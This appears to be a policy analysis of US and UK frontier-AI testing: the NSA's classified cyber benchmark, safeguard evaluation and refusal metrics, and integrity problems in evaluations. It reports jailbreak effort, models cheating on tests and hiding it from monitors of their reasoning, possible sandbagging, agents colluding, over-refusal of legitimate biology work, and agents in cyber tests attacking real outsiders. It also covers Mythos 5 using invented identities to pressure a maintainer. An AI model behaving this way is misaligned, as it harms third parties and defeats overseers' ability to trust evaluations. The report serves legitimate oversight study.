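On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed the executive order behind the reported pause. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a testing scheme for cyber capabilities.

The scheme begins with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director consults other officials and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners", who also get the model early. The partners are meant to use it to make critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, more secure.

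Anthropic had already tried something similar. It delayed the public release of Mythos and shared a preview with 150 key players in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Anthropic hoped they could find and fix software flaws before attackers got a comparable model.

An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. That may be too optimistic, because the 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, not its public release. A developer that gave the government 30 days and then gave its partners another 30 would hold the model back from the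 public for two months.

Thirty days is probably enough for automated cyber tests, because a single run can take only hours, but it is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's eight-week study.

The order doesn't call for such a trial anyway, because its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model could be very useful to a weapon-maker and still fall outside the scheme if it was mediocre at hacking. CAISI still handles biological and chemical testing under its separate agreements. NIST, the centre's parent, is consulted on setting up the scheme, but the order does not name it among the bodies that advise the NSA's director on the threshold.

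Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but has no say over the label. The label has no stated penalty, but it could affect how customers and officials treat a company.

The Congressional Research Service sees the opposite risk, that the scheme may miss dangerous models because a major developer declines to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers. The order also provides no new money.

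### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the scheme roughly on time. On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the tests were final, but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

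The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would affect Britain most. UK AISI has since published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so the framework has evidently not ended all such sharing.

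Conner argues more broadly that the scheme is voluntary in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He relies mainly on events in June. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

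OpenAI agreed to a request, and the order had not created a licensing requirement. But a request carries more pressure when a competitor has just lost its product. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to officials exercising unlimited power in secret. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly warns that the government can suspend a developer's main product "under criteria the public has never seen".

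Just Security, a legal publication, had argued that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But officials were able to take a model off the market without a licensing scheme, by using export controls. Anthropic has since put newer Fable models on sale, so the suspension was not a permanent ban on that line. Two cases are too few to establish a general system of licensing, but they are enough that developers probably do not see the government's requests as voluntary.

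The White House's most visible step since August has been a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. It calls for internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, a company team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

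The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It also leaves the main questions about the NSA's scheme unanswered, because it calls for companies to arrange their own checks and does not specify what the government tests.

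### Who checks the classified benchmark?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Its tasks might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about or how the agency's hackers work. A developer that saw the tasks could also train its model to do badly enough to avoid the label.

Secrecy also hides mistakes. If the NSA marked answers wrongly or gave models too little computing power, as other testers have done, a developer might have no way to notice, because the order requires officials to share assessments only "as appropriate". A mistaken score could be low enough to let a dangerous model through without a review, or high enough to burden a harmless one.

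The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, and criticizes the lack of outside validation for either judgment. The order explicitly has the director determine the threshold but is less clear about who applies it to each model. Even if another official formally applied it, that official would still be using a threshold and a benchmark that the NSA had shaped.

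The federation proposes keeping the benchmark classified and having the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they aren't funded by the companies whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that this would take more time and resources, but thinks it is manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

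This addresses the risk of technical error well but is weaker against political pressure, because the centres depend on government sponsors and some already work with the agencies they would be checking. An assessor that also reported to Congress would be more independent. The NSA could also publish the number of tasks, the broad skills they cover, the computing budget and the margin of error without revealing any of the tasks. UK AISI publishes much of this information about its cyber ranges, and its tests have remained difficult enough to be useful.

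There is much less reason for secrecy about how trusted partners are chosen. No public criteria determine who can become one, although early access could give a company months of protection or a commercial advantage. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Requiring partners to operate critical infrastructure and be able to keep a model secure would reveal almost nothing to an attacker, and it would make favouritism easier to spot. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly grants early access to one political party before an election and denies it to the other.

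### Britain's promise and the bills in Congress

Britain also depends on developers' consent. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and that July the new government said it would seek suitable legislation. Ministers then delayed the bill in 2025.

UK AISI has nevertheless done extensive testing without a law, and it publishes some results by name, including some unflattering to the developer. Companies benefit from its expertise, and refusing access would look bad. But consent is least dependable when the institute needs it most, such as when a company is racing a competitor or expects a damaging result. A law could guarantee access in those cases.

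| Route | Main subjects | Developer's consent | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's agreements | Cyber, biology, chemistry | Needed for closed models | Assessments of Chinese models; little on unreleased American ones |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber | Needed for access but not for the label | The order, but not the benchmark or the framework |
| NNSA's work with Anthropic | Nuclear, radiological | Needed | That tests took place, and one classifier's performance |
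| UK AISI | Cyber, biology, chemistry | Needed for closed models | Methods and some results by name |

Several bills proposed in the U.S. Congress would make testing mandatory rather than voluntary. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Conner mentions the AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to address the government's power to restrict a model. He wants any such power to be temporary and subject to public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

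*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compared the three main proposals on frontier models. None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ most in when the government could intervene. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, a kind of licensing that Trump's order disclaims. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could follow a model during development instead of waiting for a 30-day window at the end.

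Any of these would give American testers a firmer basis for their work than the present mixture of agreements, requests and export controls. A public statute would also give developers rules to cite if officials treated them unfairly. But the law might take effect too late for the models that prompted it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can handle would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

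## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Evaluators test a model's safeguards by sending it requests it should refuse and examining its responses. They need to find out which harmful requests the safeguards cover, how often the safeguards fail, how useful the model's answers are when they fail, and how much effort an attacker needs to get past them. A developer that publishes only a refusal rate reports how often the safeguards fail but leaves out the rest.

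### What a refusal rate leaves out

SecureBio's benchmark BioTIER has 398 hazardous biology prompts that a model should refuse when they come from the general public, and 144 benign ones that it should answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) reports that the 52 models tested refused between 5.6 and 96.4 percent of the hazardous prompts. The four most cautious, all Claude models, refused at least 94 percent. A single theme, which SecureBio does not name, accounted for more than 40 percent of the hazardous prompts that each of these four answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Even models with high overall refusal rates would have done little to stop an attacker interested in it, so evaluators need to report results by topic.

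A safeguard can also fail harmlessly if the model agrees to help but its answer is too vague or mistaken to use. BioTIER doesn't detect this because it records only whether the model supplied what the user asked for, not whether the answer was right. The UK AI Security Institute checked accuracy when it got past the safeguards of leading systems, and found that the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

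The institute measures effort by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer many different requests it should refuse. In tests for biological misuse on two systems released six months apart, an expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than 7 hours and a new attack to break the second. Both would have failed a pass-or-fail test, although the second took about 40 times as long to break. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert, but a well-funded group could easily spare 7 hours.

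Progress has been uneven. The institute often found safeguards outside biology much easier to get past, and some recent systems failed against basic, widely available attacks. More capable models are not automatically better protected. In data from a public competition, general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into it.

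### The model and the filter in front of it

A refusal can come from the model itself or from a filter that blocks the request or the answer. The difference matters to testers because a developer can change a filter without retraining the model, or switch it off for some customers. In one test of GPT-5.5 on legitimate biology tasks, a filter blocked 40 percent of attempts and the model itself declined another 4 percent. Testing without the filter might have missed most of these refusals, though the model could have declined some of the requests the filter blocked.

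A safeguard result applies only to the configuration tested. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major way a developer offers a model, because customers on different platforms may get different protections. It also notes that current evaluations mostly test model-level safeguards rather than the whole system, which includes access controls and monitoring after release.

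Results can go out of date within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July with the same prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's rate held steady. By July, a filter had also taken over almost all of Gemini's refusals from the model. A system card published at launch could not have included these changes, and SecureBio now repeats the test regularly.

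### Requests with no stated malice

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, shows how much a request's framing can matter. CAISI wrote 30 single-message cyber requests and, because many cyber tasks are dual use, gave each a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent the requests as written, and again using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times.

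CAISI also measured how many relevant keywords each answer contained. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A tester who counted only how often the model complied could have mistaken a nearly useless answer for a serious failure.

CAISI then gave the model ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, none of them framed as openly malicious. It counted how many turns, or messages, a model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the tasks.

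The model apparently responds more to a stated intention than to the work itself, and an attacker can leave the intention out. Refusing openly malicious requests may stop a careless or impulsive user, but it offers little protection against anyone who has planned a serious attack. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards also let exploit work through.

Refusing all exploit work would be a poor remedy, because security teams write exploits to learn which flaws to fix first. Their requests may look the same as a criminal's. To tell them apart, a developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as who the customer is, whether they have permission to test the target, and how else they have used the account. Z.ai could collect this from customers of its own service but not from people who run GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

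Both samples were small, so even a model that refused all 30 malicious requests might fail to refuse nearly 10 percent of similar ones, at 95 percent confidence. Ten exploit tasks without a refusal are consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 26 percent, but even at that rate most such work would be unprotected. The number of turns before a block can also be misleading, because a model blocked at turn 250 may already have done the dangerous part.

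CAISI also asked the models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. These results don't show how useful the answers were, because CAISI did not grade their accuracy. CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters. This is a fair comparison for somebody choosing which model to misuse, but it doesn't show which company trained its model better or how safe Z.ai's own service is.

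### The cost of refusing legitimate work

If a test included only hazardous requests, a model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both refusals of legitimate requests and failures to refuse hazardous ones. It includes 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that resemble research but conceal a hazard. The researchers tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and agent software, running every task three times.

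Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. Random refusals would produce equal rates for both, so most combinations did worse than chance at telling them apart on this benchmark.

The refusal rates for hazardous and routine tasks rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations. The systems differed mainly in how cautious they were, not in how well they recognised danger. A developer could raise or lower both rates by making its filter stricter or looser, without becoming any better at spotting hazards. Ranking the systems on one rate alone would therefore be misleading, whether it put the system that refused 62 percent of hazardous tasks first for safety or the one that refused only 7 percent of routine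 tasks first overall.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards react mostly to the wording of a request. That is plausible, but they partly built the result into the test. They hid the hazards in attached data and kept obvious warning words out of those tasks, while the routine tasks contained many such words. The benchmark shows that these safeguards can miss hazardous tasks and wrongly flag routine ones, but it does not estimate how often they do so in everyday use.

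Models might recognize more hazardous tasks if they reasoned more closely about them. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the hazardous tasks, up from 13 percent. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose more, from 4 to 20 percent. The filters also blocked so many requests that few runs remained to test the models' own judgment.

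Some models detect a hidden purpose. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task whose wording conceals its malicious intent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. But this is only one task, and refusing it doesn't show that a model would detect a hazard hidden in a data file.

On BioTIER, where users ask for information directly, models did much better at separating the two kinds of request.

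| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20, May 2026 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

The best choice among these models depends on how a developer weighs answering hazardous prompts against refusing benign ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused 16 percentage points more of the hazardous prompts than Grok 4.20, but also about 20 points more of the benign ones. That could be worthwhile if a missed hazard might contribute to a catastrophe, but benign questions are far more common, as they are for the nuclear classifier, so the extra refusals would affect many more people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a newer model, refused 62.9 percent of the highest-risk prompts and answered 97.2 percent of the benign ones.

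Stronger safeguards don't always make a model refuse more harmless prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's 28-point improvement had no effect on its answers to benign prompts. Most of the Claude models' mistaken refusals were of harmless questions about risky subjects, so defining what is dangerous more precisely might prevent many of them.

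Marshall and colleagues found that only a few models refused many benign prompts, which seems to contradict Wintermute and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the tasks. BioTIER consists of single questions, whereas an agent may need dozens of steps to complete a task, and a refusal at any step can end it. If a filter wrongly blocked 2 percent of steps, independently of one another, it would stop about 45 percent of 30-step tasks.

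Newer models may also be stricter. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of benign prompts in October and 57 percent in early November.

Over-refusal can drive honest users to models with weaker safeguards. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a 2026 post on a researcher's blog (bede.im), describes a question about a laboratory method used to detect microbes in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer it on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist rated the best two open-weight answers above Opus 5's. One question can't show how common such refusals are, but it does show that a refused user can get an answer from an open-weight model instead.

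### From test results to an argument for safety

A set of refusal rates doesn't tell a developer whether its safeguards are good enough. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, proposes five steps for reaching that decision:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the planned safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out, those that stop users from getting harmful help, and those that keep the other protections effective over time.
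3. Gather evidence that they work, from attacks by skilled testers, fixed sets of requests and automated tests. Outsiders should collect or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because attackers will find new methods.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why, preferably with outside review and a public version.

The first step matters because it gives testers a claim about the system that they can check. They can look for counterexamples to "The safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks", whereas no test of the model could refute "Users may not carry out cyberattacks", which is a rule for customers. The choice of requirement also affects the result. GLM-5.2 would come close to meeting a requirement to refuse openly malicious requests, but would clearly fail a requirement to prevent exploit development.

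The justification in the fifth step can be a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British military standard that defines one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use. If a model lacks a dangerous ability, its developer can base the argument on capability tests alone. Otherwise, the argument has to rely on safeguards.

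*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of this second type for a hypothetical AI assistant. Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team (people whose job is to attack the safeguards) tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how many requests each attacker gets answered over time. Each answer receives a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The developer also adds time to each attacker's total for the accounts that the attacker would lose to bans.

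The developer then estimates how much this delay reduces the risk. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success without the model, 1 percent with an unprotected model and 0.2 percent with a protected one. The protected model helps less because getting past the safeguards uses up most of the time it saves. The expected number of successful attacks a year is 0.1 without the model, 1 with the unprotected model and 0.2 with the protected one. The protected model therefore adds 0.1 a year, or one attack every ten years, and the developer compares that with the limit it set beforehand. If a new jailbreak raised a novice's chance to 0.4 percent, the added risk would triple. Under the plan Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer keeps testing after release, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the risk reaches the limit.

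The argument is weakest in its inputs, because nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack or how long they would persist. The developer has to survey specialists, whose estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The argument also assumes that the red team is more skilled than the novices, that its requests resemble theirs, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. It covers only novices on a single route to harm, and would need different evidence for a state or an expert team. Still, a critic can challenge any of these assumptions and recalculate the risk, which isn't possible when a company says only that its safeguards are "robust". UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one option among several, alongside making society better able to withstand attacks.

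### When anyone can download the model

Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their argument, which depends on the developer being able to respond when safeguards fail. Their example allows a month to correct a problem, but a developer can't correct a copy that someone has already downloaded. Refusal training stays with the copy, but UK AISI says people with the weights can often reverse it easily. Its cyber tests of recent open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

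If a closed model takes 7 hours to break into, its developer can find the weakness and fix it, so the next attacker has to start again. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the refusals and share the altered copy, so nobody else has to do the work. The best open-weight model in Marshall and colleagues' study, GPT-oss 120B, refused 47 percent of hazardous prompts, but even a score of 100 percent would describe only the unaltered version. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

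A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls such methods "capability limitation". They require a different test, in which evaluators train the model further on the missing material and measure how much training it takes to restore the dangerous ability.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes such a test on small language models (6.9 billion parameters each) whose training data excluded text on dual-use biology. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, whereas earlier protections had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models removed the unwanted abilities without much damage to the rest, but that the protection did not necessarily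 survive further training. Filtering is probably harder to apply to cyberattacks, because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming. An agent with internet access might also look up some of the information its developer left out.

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. The UK AI Security Institute still values closed models' safeguards because they give defenders time. Both views imply that evaluators should run the same requests on the best open-weight model. If it gives a good answer to a question that a closed model refuses, the refusal will inconvenience honest users but do little to stop an attacker.

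## Keeping tests contained and scores valid

Two problems with testing became much more obvious in 2026: models broke the rules to reach answers, and agents taking cyber tests attacked real people and companies. The problems are related, because the agents were usually still trying to pass the test when they attacked outsiders.

### How often models cheat

In a cyber test, testers ask a model to hack, so they need a clear line between the hacking they asked for and any other kind. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules explicitly forbid. Examples include searching the internet for someone else's solution and attacking a machine that isn't the target. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

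UK AISI had a language model read the record of each run and flag any cheating. All five models in the study tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate was 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview.

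The percentages suggest that every model had 475 runs. If so, the gap between the highest and lowest cheating rates is probably real, but the gaps among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. UK AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

These rates are minimums, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. UK AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. They know of no cheating that has inflated a published score, but they may have missed some too.

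Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When UK AISI asked models about runs in which they had cheated, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but described it as allowed, which may have been an honest misreading of the rules.

Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough to catch cheating. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write out, wrote none in 87 percent of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of its cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Evaluators therefore have to watch what a model does and treat its own account as supporting evidence at most.

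### One model, three scores

Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score the run. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four without cheating, fails three and cheats on the other three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 57 percent if the testers discard the runs where it cheated.

In June, METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested using the same agent software. METR measured the time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, whereas UK AISI uses 80 percent for cyber tasks.

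| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The standard method put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the most generous method put it beyond what the tasks could measure.

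METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. This judgment is reasonable but much weaker than a measurement, and the other benchmarks may have had the same problem. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

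In a cyber misuse test, counting cheating as failure could understate the ability the test is supposed to measure. A model that breaks into the marking software hasn't done the task, but it has still broken into a system, and the test's rules wouldn't constrain a criminal using the model. A model that looks up a published solution has shown much less. Testers should therefore publish two scores, one counting cheating as success and one counting it as failure, and describe the kind of cheating they found.

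### When a model recognises the test

A model could also score too low by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Like too little elicitation, sandbagging can hide a danger.

To sandbag only during tests, a model would have to recognise that it was being tested, and some models can. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was considerably aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April 2026 experiment in which an agent in an isolated environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Neither finding shows that a model underperformed on purpose. In a study published in December 2025, UK AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

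METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, testers would need to determine whether training had stopped the misbehaviour or taught the model to hide it. METR thinks they couldn't do so through an ordinary pre-release test without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The British incident

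On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. The *Incident Report* traces the data to a cyber challenge that the institute had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

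In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Its investigation found no resulting harm, though the institute acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of 35 Sol runs were affected. These numbers are a poor estimate of how often either model would behave this way from a fresh start, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The results are also weak evidence about ordinary use, where the developers' filters would be on.

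UK AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. The access was meant to let them download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. UK AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt made the challenge seem solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. The mistake can't explain all the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

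The institute had no dedicated live monitoring of the test, so general security monitoring raised the alert afterwards. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. UK AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

Testers at UK AISI now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The institute is also adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It is auditing past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. An update on 1 October described further security changes and remaining work.

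### Did the model think it was a game?

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British test in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a sincere belief that its targets were simulated can't explain all its behaviour.

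Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, almost anything a model did could be excused if it wrote that it was probably being tested.

It is unclear whether newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

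### OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents

A week before the British alert, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately run the test without the filters it uses in its products. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

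A main cause of the incident was that the agents were trying to cheat to pass ExploitGym, a benchmark with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. Many agents already had an answer that OpenAI's marking software would have accepted, but they wrongly concluded that they needed more, so the attack did not raise their scores.

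METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately helped each other cheat over one week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or planned remedies.

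Readers have only OpenAI's account of those. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

Better software alone would not have been enough. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using forbidden communication and internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI now requires reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as Sol is trained or tested with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the training or testing unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the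 alert is false.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, even though their prompts said they had none. In one incident, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

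Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them. Not all had a live connection, so the rate among those that did could be much higher than six in 141,006. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, which the earlier search had missed and Anthropic found while assembling transcripts for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

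The three models in the first report reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but by the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. The faults it identified in the models were motivated reasoning about whether the targets were real and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

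Irregular also found a case involving OpenAI's models, which had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Realism and containment

Agents attacked outsiders from test environments that were deliberately given internet access, from ones that had it by accident, and from one that was supposed to be sealed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

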